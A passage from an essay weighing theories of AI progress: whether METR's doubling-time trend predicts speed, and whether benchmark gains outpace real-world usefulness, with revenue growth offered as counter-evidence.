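The theory that a new method takes over when the present one weakens has done less well at predicting speed. METR's original seven-month doubling time underestimated Mythos Preview's result by even more than Greenblatt's forecast did. The theory can still hold if each new method may bring its own growth rate, but then the old trend no longer predicts very much. Its supporters can still reasonably expect a new method when the present one weakens, but they can't predict when that will happen.

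### The case that tests improved more than practice

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, summed up the fourth view by writing that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. Second Thoughts gives an older example of this gap. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

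The best argument for this view is that AI does better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, a difference that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call a "growing chasm". METR's judgment tasks and Naam's comparison with company data also support this argument, although Naam's figures probably exaggerate the gap.

Revenue is the main evidence against Patel's version. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark, because companies are unlikely to keep paying more for something that doesn't help them. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even a group of AI enthusiasts had predicted. Marcus had expected price wars to keep revenue low, and so far he has been wrong. He also predicted that profits would be hard to make, but that can't be checked from revenue figures alone.

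Revenue is an indirect measure of benefits, since firms may pay for experiments that fail, and Todd notes that competition can also hold prices well below the product's value. But it does show that customers found more uses for the models than Patel's line suggests. This evidence is less of a problem for Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who already call AI transformative but claim that institutions will adapt more slowly than models improve. Testing that claim requires following how firms, schools and governments change over several years.
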